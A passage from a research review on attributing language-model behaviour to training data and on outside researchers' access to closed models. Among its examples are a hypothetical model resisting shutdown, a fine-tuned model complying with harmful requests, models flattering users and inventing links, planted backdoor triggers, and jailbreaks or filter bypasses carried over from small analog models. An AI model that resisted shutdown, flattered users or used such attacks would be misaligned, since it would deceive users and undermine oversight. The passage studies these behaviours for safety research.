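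*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used this index to compare a model's answers with all of its training data, including the post-training data. For Olmo 2 32B, that is 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data. It keeps those that are long and contain unusual words, about 23 in an answer of average length, and fetches up to ten documents for each. This took about 4.5 seconds per answer on a machine without a GPU. The documents were only moderately relevant. GPT-4o gave the top document an average score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

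Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes. In an invented example, a model that is about to be shut down writes "Let me finish my work before you switch me off", and a search finds that exact sentence in a short story in its training data. Researchers retrain the model without the story. It now writes "Please wait until I'm done", and it still resists shutdown in 30 percent of tests. They then put the story back, remove 40,000 forum posts by people who hate being interrupted at work, and retrain the model again. None of the posts mentions AI or contains the sentence, but the rate falls to 12 percent. The posts caused much of the behaviour, but a text search would have found only the story, which supplied the wording.

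The same gap between wording and choice appears in real outputs. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by Olmo 2 32B. Of the text that matched the training data, 86 percent was in the model's reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and only about 1 percent in the decision. A decision is presumably a few words long, so there was little to match, but many outputs that interest alignment researchers are short choices like these.

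Exact matching also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On passages of more than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source first much less often than a rival method did, because each new name broke the match.

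### Estimating influence

Influence estimation approximates how a model's behaviour would have changed if training had given one document slightly more or less weight. In principle, it can find documents that share no wording with the output.

The calculation starts with gradients. A document's gradient, g(z), is a list of numbers showing how the model's loss on document z changes as each weight changes. The gradient g(q) does the same for a query q, such as a test question with its answer. The standard estimate, as *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes it, is a dot product of the two, adjusted by a matrix called the Hessian:

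influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the training loss, and dividing by it accounts for some combinations of model weights moving more easily than others. A positive influence means that counting the document more heavily in training would lower the loss on the query. Removing the document from a training set of n documents would raise that loss by roughly the influence divided by n.

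If a model has only two weights and we ignore H for simplicity, a query with the gradient (2, 1) and a document with the gradient (3, −1) give an influence of 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so the document made the model better on that query. A document with the gradient (−1, −1) would score −3, so it made the model worse.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes several ways round this. Some methods approximate H, for example by treating each layer separately. Others project every gradient onto a much smaller number of directions, which roughly preserves the dot products. A third approach follows the path of training and adds up the dot products at several checkpoints:

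influence(z, q) ≈ Σₖ ηₖ gₖ(q) · gₖ(z)

Here ηₖ is the learning rate at checkpoint k, and gₖ is a gradient calculated at that checkpoint. This version doesn't require a Hessian, but it works only if the developer has published checkpoints.

All these estimates assume that the formula, which describes a tiny change in weighting near the end of training, also predicts the effect of leaving out thousands of documents from the start. That assumption is questionable because such a large change could alter the course of training.

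*Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a document may also score highly because it shares something incidental with the query, and that earlier studies of pretraining data did not explicitly check for this. In *Concept Influence* (2026), for example, ordinary influence functions matched a query about violent revenge with groups of training examples about legal frameworks and tax, apparently because such words appeared in the prompt. Results also depend on the attribution method, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports a preferred claim.

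### Social reasoning in Olmo 3

*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses influence estimates to investigate which parts of the Dolma 3 pretraining data support the social reasoning of Olmo 3 7B, meaning its ability to interpret people's feelings and intentions. The group, led from Georgia Tech, sorted documents into 576 categories by combining 24 topics with 24 formats, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category. The sample of 5.68 million documents contains about 10.5 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the training mix.

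They estimated each document's influence on four multiple-choice tests with TrackStar, one of the methods that make the formula practical to compute. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two are parts of MMLU, one testing knowledge of social science and the other knowledge of science and technology. Scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so they averaged the scores within each category.

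Across the 576 categories, SocialIQA scores correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with scores on the other three tests, which correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. (One caption in the paper gives 0.53 instead of 0.76.) Knowledge of social science therefore seems to depend on much the same text as knowledge of physics or engineering, especially documentation. SocialIQA performance depended more on literature, social life, customer support and question-and-answer pages.

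The highest-scoring category for SocialIQA was the combination of literature and customer support, at 16 standard deviations above the average category. On the other tests, it scored 2 to 7 standard deviations below average. Documents in this category are short, averaging 245 words, and contain a lot of dialogue. Dialogue is only part of the pattern, though, since half of the 20 highest-scoring categories consisted of long explanatory text. The scores are averages per document, and the largest category in Dolma 3 has more than 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, so a rare category could have the highest score and still have contributed little to the finished model.

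To test cause and effect, the group used machine unlearning, further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents. Within each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random ones, using three seeds. Matlin and colleagues report how much more accuracy the model lost in the first case:

| Test | Extra loss of accuracy (median, percentage points) |
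|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 |
| MMLU science and technology | 0.20 |
| MMLU social science | 0.17 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 |

The influence scores clearly passed this test only on SocialIQA. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the documents scored as important did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones.

Unlearning is different from deleting training data, though Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes the experiment as asking what would happen if the researchers deleted the data. Unlearning pushes a finished model away from certain documents and may damage what it learned from others. It also cannot show whether a model that had never read those documents would have learned the same skill from other sources. The group repeated the study on Comma and DCLM 7B. The unlearning result replicated on both, but the influential categories were specific to each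 model and its corpus, so the link with dialogue-rich writing may not generalize to other language models.

The project used about 37,000 GPU-hours on H200s, which are H100s with more and faster memory. Tice and colleagues needed just over half as many to pretrain a model of similar size on less text. Some of the project's hours went to sorting 1.26 billion documents into categories, which later studies need not repeat. Even so, tracing does not always take less compute than pretraining. A group that already suspects a particular kind of text of causing the behaviour, and can accept a smaller model, may do better to train one model with the text and one without.

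### Removing examples and retraining

Testing a suspected cause directly means removing the documents, retraining, and comparing the result with a model trained after removing the same number at random. If the two models behave alike, the removed documents may still have contributed to the behaviour, because other documents may teach the same thing. For Olmo 3 7B, each such run would take about eleven times as much compute as one of Tice and colleagues' runs. Preference training takes far less compute, so researchers at Goodfire were able to retrain many times, but their findings concern post-training and are not direct evidence about pretraining data.

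In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a safety failure in Olmo 2 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. As with persona vectors, they subtracted the model's average activations for refusals from those for complying answers, using 150 such prompts, to get a direction, b, for the change in behaviour. They made the same subtraction for each of the 378,000 preference pairs, taking the rejected answer from the preferred one to get d, and scored the pair by cosine similarity:

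score = b · d ÷ (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

A high score means the pair rewards the change that appeared in the model. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected answer refused it.

Xiao and Aranguri then edited the data and repeated DPO from the same checkpoint. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, 8 percent of the total, cut harmful answers by 63 percent. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs cut them by 78 percent but slightly lowered mathematics performance. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the four worst models cut harmful answers by 84 percent.

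They also ranked the pairs with a gradient-based influence method. It did better than their own method when they removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. It also took 128 H100-hours, compared with 12 for theirs. Only retraining could show which ranking to trust.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to find such problems before training. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. If a group of features was more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, they predicted that DPO would strengthen it. The comparison requires both answers in every pair, and Ai2 publishes both for the roughly 260,000 pairs in its Dolci dataset. The predictions explained 90 percent of the variation in how features changed in Llama 3.1 8B, and 58 percent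 when the changes were tied to particular kinds of prompt.

Few people would think to test for some of the predicted changes. The model began to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, and its answers on sensitive subjects included more links, almost all of them invented. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found similar predictability in Olmo 3 7B. Safety-related values strengthened during supervised fine-tuning and weakened during DPO, and predictions from the preference data alone had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the changes during DPO.

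Finding the examples responsible for a behaviour did not always make it possible to remove the behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress four behaviours tied to particular prompts, and only one, inventing links, fell by a statistically reliable amount. For another, writing a questionable kind of fan fiction, they filtered examples out of the preference data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They then found a much larger group of such examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. Researchers who search the data from one training stage can therefore find real contributors but miss the main source in another, which is a strong reason for developers to publish the data for every stage.

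### Repeating a whole pretraining run

An experiment that removes documents from pretraining makes sense only if training on the unaltered data reproduces the original model's results. In September 2026, Amirkhanyan and colleagues at Google matched Olmo 3 7B using Ai2's public data mix and a slightly simpler learning-rate schedule, which is good evidence that Ai2's release meets this condition.

The reproduction was not fully independent, since the Google team started from Ai2's untrained weights and the announcement lists the Ai2 team among its authors. But a shorter run from new random weights also followed Ai2's loss curve closely for about 50,000 steps, 3.5 percent of the full run. The team has not yet repeated the long-context stage or post-training, so it is not known whether the resulting assistant would behave the same way.

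A fault in the new run's data loader let the model memorise its training text, so the run seemed to be doing better than the original until tests on held-out text revealed the problem. In an experiment with altered data, a fault like this in one arm could easily be mistaken for an effect of the missing documents, so researchers should compare held-out results as well as training loss.

### Legal and practical limits

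Developers of the leading closed models do not publish their training text, and neither do most developers of open-weight models. These methods therefore work mainly on models such as Olmo 3, which are well behind the frontier. If a behaviour appears only in more capable models, researchers have no public corpus to search.

Copyright is one obstacle to publishing training data. A permissive licence on a web corpus generally covers the collection but not the copyright in each page, so an author can still object to copies being distributed. In 2023 the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance got Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, removed from the site that hosted it. Books3 was part of the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia. After such a removal, the public corpus no longer matches the model's training data, and a search that finds nothing may only mean that the text has been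 taken down.

The Common Pile greatly reduces this risk by including only public-domain and openly licensed text. This excludes most recent novels and journalism, which may contain a good deal of what people write about dangerous AI. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that better search tools also make copyrighted and personal text easier to find. Partly for this reason, Matlin and colleagues release influence scores only for whole categories, so anyone who wants to check a single document has to repeat the calculation.

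AI-written text makes the causes of a model's behaviour harder to trace. Web pages collected since ChatGPT appeared in 2022 contain a growing amount of it, and developers also add it on purpose, as Ettinger and colleagues did with the reasoning examples in Olmo 3's midtraining. When researchers trace a behaviour to such text, the behaviour may have come from the model that wrote it, and that model's training data is usually secret.

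The main weakness is still the lack of retraining to test influence estimates. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which these estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data. Many evaluations avoid the expense of retraining by checking whether a method ranks documents containing a known fact near the top, which is easier than predicting a change in behaviour. At small scale, though, a university group could do the retraining. The ten runs of a billion-parameter model that cost about $8,200 at rental prices could be split into five trained without the suspected documents and five trained without randomly chosen ones, though computing the influence estimates would cost extra.

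## Structured access to closed models

Outsiders cannot retrain the most capable models, because the developers keep the weights. They use these models through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to the company's servers. Structured access means that people use a closed model under the developer's control and on its terms. Toby Shevlane proposed the idea in 2022 as a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it private, and Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager applied it to outside research in 2023. An ordinary API is the simplest form. Charnock and colleagues explain that an API with deeper access could let researchers run some tests on a model's internals without being able to copy it.

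### What a developer could grant

| What the outsider gets | Alignment questions it opens |
|---|---|
| Queries and answers | How often does the finished assistant misbehave, and does a different prompt change that? |
| Output probabilities | Has a tendency shifted by too little to show up in a few hundred answers? |
| Fine-tuning through the API | Does narrow training cause broad misbehaviour, and how quickly do safeguards wear off? |
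| Internal activations | Does the model represent a trait internally, and does pushing on that representation change what it does? |
| The base model | Which behaviours were present before post-training? |
| Intermediate checkpoints | When did a behaviour appear? |
| Descriptions of the training data | Did the model read much text on a given theme? |
| An experiment that the developer runs to the outsider's design | Does a particular kind of text cause a behaviour in a model of this size? |

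Access to output probabilities can greatly reduce the number of queries a study needs. Suppose one version of a model picks the harmful option on a question 1 percent of the time and another picks it 1.2 percent of the time. The difference between two measured rates has a standard error of √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), where n is the number of answers from each version. For the gap to be twice that error, a researcher would need about 22,000 answers from each version. If the API returned the probability of each option, one query to each version would be enough. This works less well for models that reason at length before answering, because the probability then depends on the reasoning and the researcher has to sample many chains of it.

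Developers have a reason to withhold these numbers. A model calculates its scores for perhaps 100,000 possible tokens from one internal vector of a few thousand numbers, so the lists of scores from different prompts can vary in only a few thousand independent ways. Somebody who collects enough lists can work out the vector's length. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used output probabilities to uncover such details about a model's size and architecture. They add that an outsider who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters may learn how to bypass the filters.

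With access to a closed base model, outside researchers could see what post-training had changed. To measure a persistence ratio, however, they would also need a second experimental arm, which only the developer could run. The nearest public example is OpenAI's midtraining test, but OpenAI chose the arms, so outsiders could not add the missing control. Outsiders who wanted to design such an experiment would need to agree with the developer in advance on the arms, the tests and the right to publish a disappointing result.

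Outsiders also need enough time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. That may be enough to run tests a group has already written, but hardly enough to fine-tune a model, find a fault in the experiment and start again.

### What the researcher programmes offer

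Most academics will encounter structured access as an award of free credits or accounts. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of 15 such programmes on 19 September 2026 and included ten in its analysis. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only frontier AI companies represented, ran six of the ten.

| Programme | Award | Stated duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Credits | 365 days |
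| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Seats | None |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Credits | None |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | Seats | 365 days |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Credits | None |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Mixed | 365 days, or about 182 for high-risk work |

The other four programmes offer credits or, for the NAIRR pilot, time on public computers. None of the ten lists base models, checkpoints or training data as its award. Credits pay for queries and anything else the company sells through its API, which may include fine-tuning. Seats are accounts for using the finished assistant, and Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted ones for scientific research groups. These seats are more useful to a chemist using Claude than to an alignment researcher studying how it came to behave as it does.

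Six of the ten programmes did not state how long access lasts, which makes it hard to plan a study that needs to use the same model again a year later. Seven reported no measure of use or results, so the number of awards may be the only public sign of whether those programmes work.

Lavinda uses the term "authorization gap" for the gap between receiving an award and having permission to use it. The programmes were mostly clear about who could apply. Lavinda expected many hidden requirements for action by the applicant's institution but found only three. However, in eight or nine of the ten programmes, the terms did not clearly establish that a researcher with an award could begin the intended work without further action by the university.

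An unanswered request for approval can stop a project. Lavinda had received a 25-seat workspace at a US university whose policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. Lavinda asked for permission to use the workspace with supervised students, on public or unrestricted scientific information. The system issued a ticket automatically, but nobody had replied 18 days later, or by the time the paper came out. By contrast, the University of Maryland publishes how its staff can get access to Claude, including where central support is not available.

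This is a single case, and Lavinda was both the applicant and the study's only author, so it shows that such a delay can happen but not how often. In the survey of programmes, AI models coded the terms in two separate passes. The results matched perfectly on what each programme awards and for how long, but they matched for only five of the ten programmes on whether a clear path led from award to use. The total of eight or nine also includes unclear terms as well as real obstacles. The findings on duration are therefore much firmer than the finding on authorization.

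### The EU code and legal protection

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than these programmes, at least for evaluators. Companies that sign it commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. Appropriate access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the code does not specify what these mean in practice.

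Charnock and colleagues propose a meaning for each of the code's terms. They read best practice as queries with minimal information, which might be enough for a small update to an existing model. The state of the art would add limited access to internals and substantial information, for a model that is clearly more capable than the last. The most innovative level would include full access to internals, fine-tuning and comprehensive information, for a step change in ability or a release that depends on the results. This is their own interpretation, and a company could defend a narrower one. It also concerns tests for dangerous capabilities. Even at the highest level, an evaluator can fine-tune a finished model but cannot choose its pretraining data. The code's provisions are also for evaluators, so they would probably not help an academic study whether science fiction in pretraining data makes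 models worse.

Researchers who test a model for harmful behaviour without an agreement risk losing their accounts or being sued, because their tests can look like the misuse that a company's terms forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed two voluntary commitments for companies. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith, public-interest research from some legal liability, provided that the researchers followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would commit the company not to close accounts over such research.

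The most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. Researchers have little protection if it depends on the goodwill of the company they are criticizing.

Because the commitments are voluntary, each researcher's protection still depends on the company's terms, and the company can withdraw its promise. In September 2026, the public terms of between five and seven of the ten programmes that Lavinda examined, depending on the coding pass, did not state who was liable for how the award was used. A safe harbour would make it safer for researchers to ask awkward questions with the access they already have, but it would not give them any new access to a model's internals.

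### What METR saw at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic gave much deeper access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic provided figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training in each area, benchmark scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. The visiting staff received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but not unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

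METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump with no other change of pace, but that the internal scores of unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders could not have made this comparison with API access alone.

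Readers can challenge some of the estimate using published figures. METR found that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Readers who think METR chose the wrong method can at least see how much the choice matters.

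Readers have to take the rest largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises that list as intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

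The redaction of the bottleneck analysis is particularly awkward because readers cannot check one of METR's main conclusions, that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An honest summary would lose little if the evidence pointed clearly one way, but another expert might have read these figures differently.

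METR's record is a reason to trust its summary, because it has publicly criticised Anthropic while depending on the company for access. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both reviews used non-public material.

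The arrangement still puts pressure on that independence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, but that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion to report.

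The redactions were still in dispute in December. Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, had asked Anthropic for the full report. The company declined on 4 December, saying the report contained commercially sensitive material whose publication could help other developers. Byrne replied the same day that this was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent the company from showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument for giving Parliament a copy seems right, but a confidential copy would not help other researchers check the work.

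METR's study was also about the pace of research, so it is only indirect evidence of what deep access could do for alignment. A team with the same access could compare an internal base model with its finished assistant, or ask the company to train a second model for comparison. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as its example of commercially sensitive material. A study of how training text shaped Claude would rely heavily on such information, and Anthropic could redact details that another group would need to replicate it.

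OpenAI started a similar scheme on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to confirm or refute particular safety claims by the developer. This would suit alignment questions well if, for instance, a company claimed that filtering its pretraining data had made a model safer. Apollo Research warns that the schemes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

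### Small analogs of closed models

A few trusted teams with access to closed models cannot do the work of a whole research field. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring every company that releases a frontier model to also release a small one that anyone could download and study. The company would train this analog model on the same data and with the same objectives as the large model, then post-train it by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one.

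The analog would have between 0.5 and 5 percent of the frontier model's parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter analog could represent a model with 160 billion to 1.6 trillion. The company would publish the weights under a permissive licence one to three months after releasing the large model, along with the training scripts or equivalent documentation and a general description of the data. The scheme would be voluntary for the first year and then compulsory, and companies that did not comply would then face fines or a temporary ban on further releases.

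#### Do the findings transfer?

The proposal depends on findings about small models carrying over to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues rely mainly on two studies of steering. In the first, Narmeen Oozeer (also a co-author of the proposal) and others planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model with 500 million parameters and found a direction in its activations that suppressed the behaviour. They then trained a small network to translate that direction into the activations of two larger models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The translated direction cut the larger models' response to the trigger from about 100 percent to less than 5 percent, within two percentage points of the result from directions found in the larger models themselves. In the second study, Andrew Lee and colleagues used a linear map to transfer seven steering directions from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion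 parameters to one with 8 billion.

These are good results, and the two experiments together cost less than $80 in GPU time. But the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Fitting the translation also requires activations from the large model, so an outsider who found a useful direction in an analog would still need the company's help to test it on the frontier model.

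The studies also test a narrower claim than the proposal needs. They show that a tool for changing a behaviour can transfer between models that both have the behaviour. They do not show that a fault that arises on its own in a frontier model will also appear in its analog, or have the same cause there. Zhao and colleagues' experiments give reason for doubt, since their two sizes of model settled on different answer formats. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may emerge only at the largest scale, and call for more research on transfer.

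They also point to Meta's Llama models, which more than 60 peer-reviewed studies have used for safety research. They report that several of the resulting tools later worked on closed models. This is strong evidence that researchers would use analogs if companies released them, but weaker evidence that researchers could learn anything about a closed model from its analog that they could not learn from Llama.

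#### Cost, secrecy and misuse

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate the cost of an 8-billion-parameter analog at $92,759, including 5,700 GPU-hours of pretraining. They based the estimate on a low-budget training recipe, and it looks far too low for a model trained on the same data as a frontier system. At the efficiency of Tice and colleagues' runs, 5,700 H100-hours would cover about 135 billion tokens. The open model Apertus was trained on 15 trillion, and a frontier model is presumably trained on at least as many. Training an analog on 15 trillion tokens would take roughly 630,000 H100-hours, or $2.2 million at the October 2026 rental price. That is 24 times the estimate but only a little over 2 percent of the frontier-model training cost assumed in the proposal, so expense is a weak objection for the companies concerned.

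A better objection is that a model trained on a company's private data may reveal something about that data or the methods behind it. The proposed size cap, delay and careful editing of the documentation are meant to reduce this risk, but every detail the company edits out to protect itself makes the analog less useful to researchers.

Misuse may be the hardest objection to answer, because the better safety findings carry over from the analog to the frontier model, the better attacks may carry over too. Somebody could develop a jailbreak on the analog, with unlimited attempts and full view of its activations, and then use it on the closed model. Before releasing the analog, the company could test whether jailbreaks developed on it work on the closed model. The suggested guidelines on output filtering would help much less, since people who download the weights can run the analog without the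 filter.

#### What an analog could show about pretraining

Even a faithful analog, trained on the same data as the closed model, would help researchers study only some questions about pretraining. They could inspect and fine-tune it, but they could not search the training text, because the company would publish only a general description. They would also have no comparison model trained on different data, so if the analog resisted shutdown, they could not tell whether stories about rogue AI were responsible.

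Distillation also makes it hard to tell whether the analog's misbehaviour comes from its own pretraining text or, as in the subliminal-learning experiments, from the finished frontier model whose outputs it learned from. Researchers could separate the two if the company also released the analog's base model from before distillation. A second base model, trained without one category of documents, would be much more useful, because it would allow a comparison that outsiders cannot afford to make. It would cost roughly $2 million, which is little for the company, and the company would not have to publish the removed documents.

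### Secrecy, independence and repeatability

Developers are right that some kinds of access are dangerous. Evaluators sometimes use a version of a model that never refuses, which could help a malicious insider plan a cyberattack. People who work with several companies may also accidentally carry technical knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of this with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors read documents on site. Some newer technical methods would let outsiders run calculations on a model or dataset without seeing it, but they are still too inefficient for the largest jobs. These measures all take staff time, which may be a more practical obstacle than the risk of a leak.

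Such safeguards control what visitors can take away, but not what they may publish, which was the difficulty in METR's case. The commercial argument against publishing is strong for an estimate of algorithmic progress, which could plainly help a competitor. The rates at which two arms misbehave would help much less, and an alignment study mostly needs to publish those rates, the documents that differed and how many there were. OpenAI released results of this kind from its midtraining test without revealing a frontier training recipe. It has also published data on perplexity, a measure of how well its models predict text, and Mowshowitz calls this an excellent sign.

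Repeating a study on a closed model is difficult even if the original researchers publish everything they are allowed to. The company may update or retire the model, and a result is less valuable if nobody can check it on the same version. Charnock and colleagues therefore want outsiders to keep access to a model after its successor appears. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, has also stressed repeatable tests and expertise alongside access.

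When a developer runs an experiment on an outsider's behalf, the remedy would be fairly easy. The company could keep the weights of both arms and let a second group, chosen by somebody else, test them through an interface. The second group would still have to trust the company about how it had trained the two models, but it could check whether they behaved differently and try questions the first group had not thought to ask.
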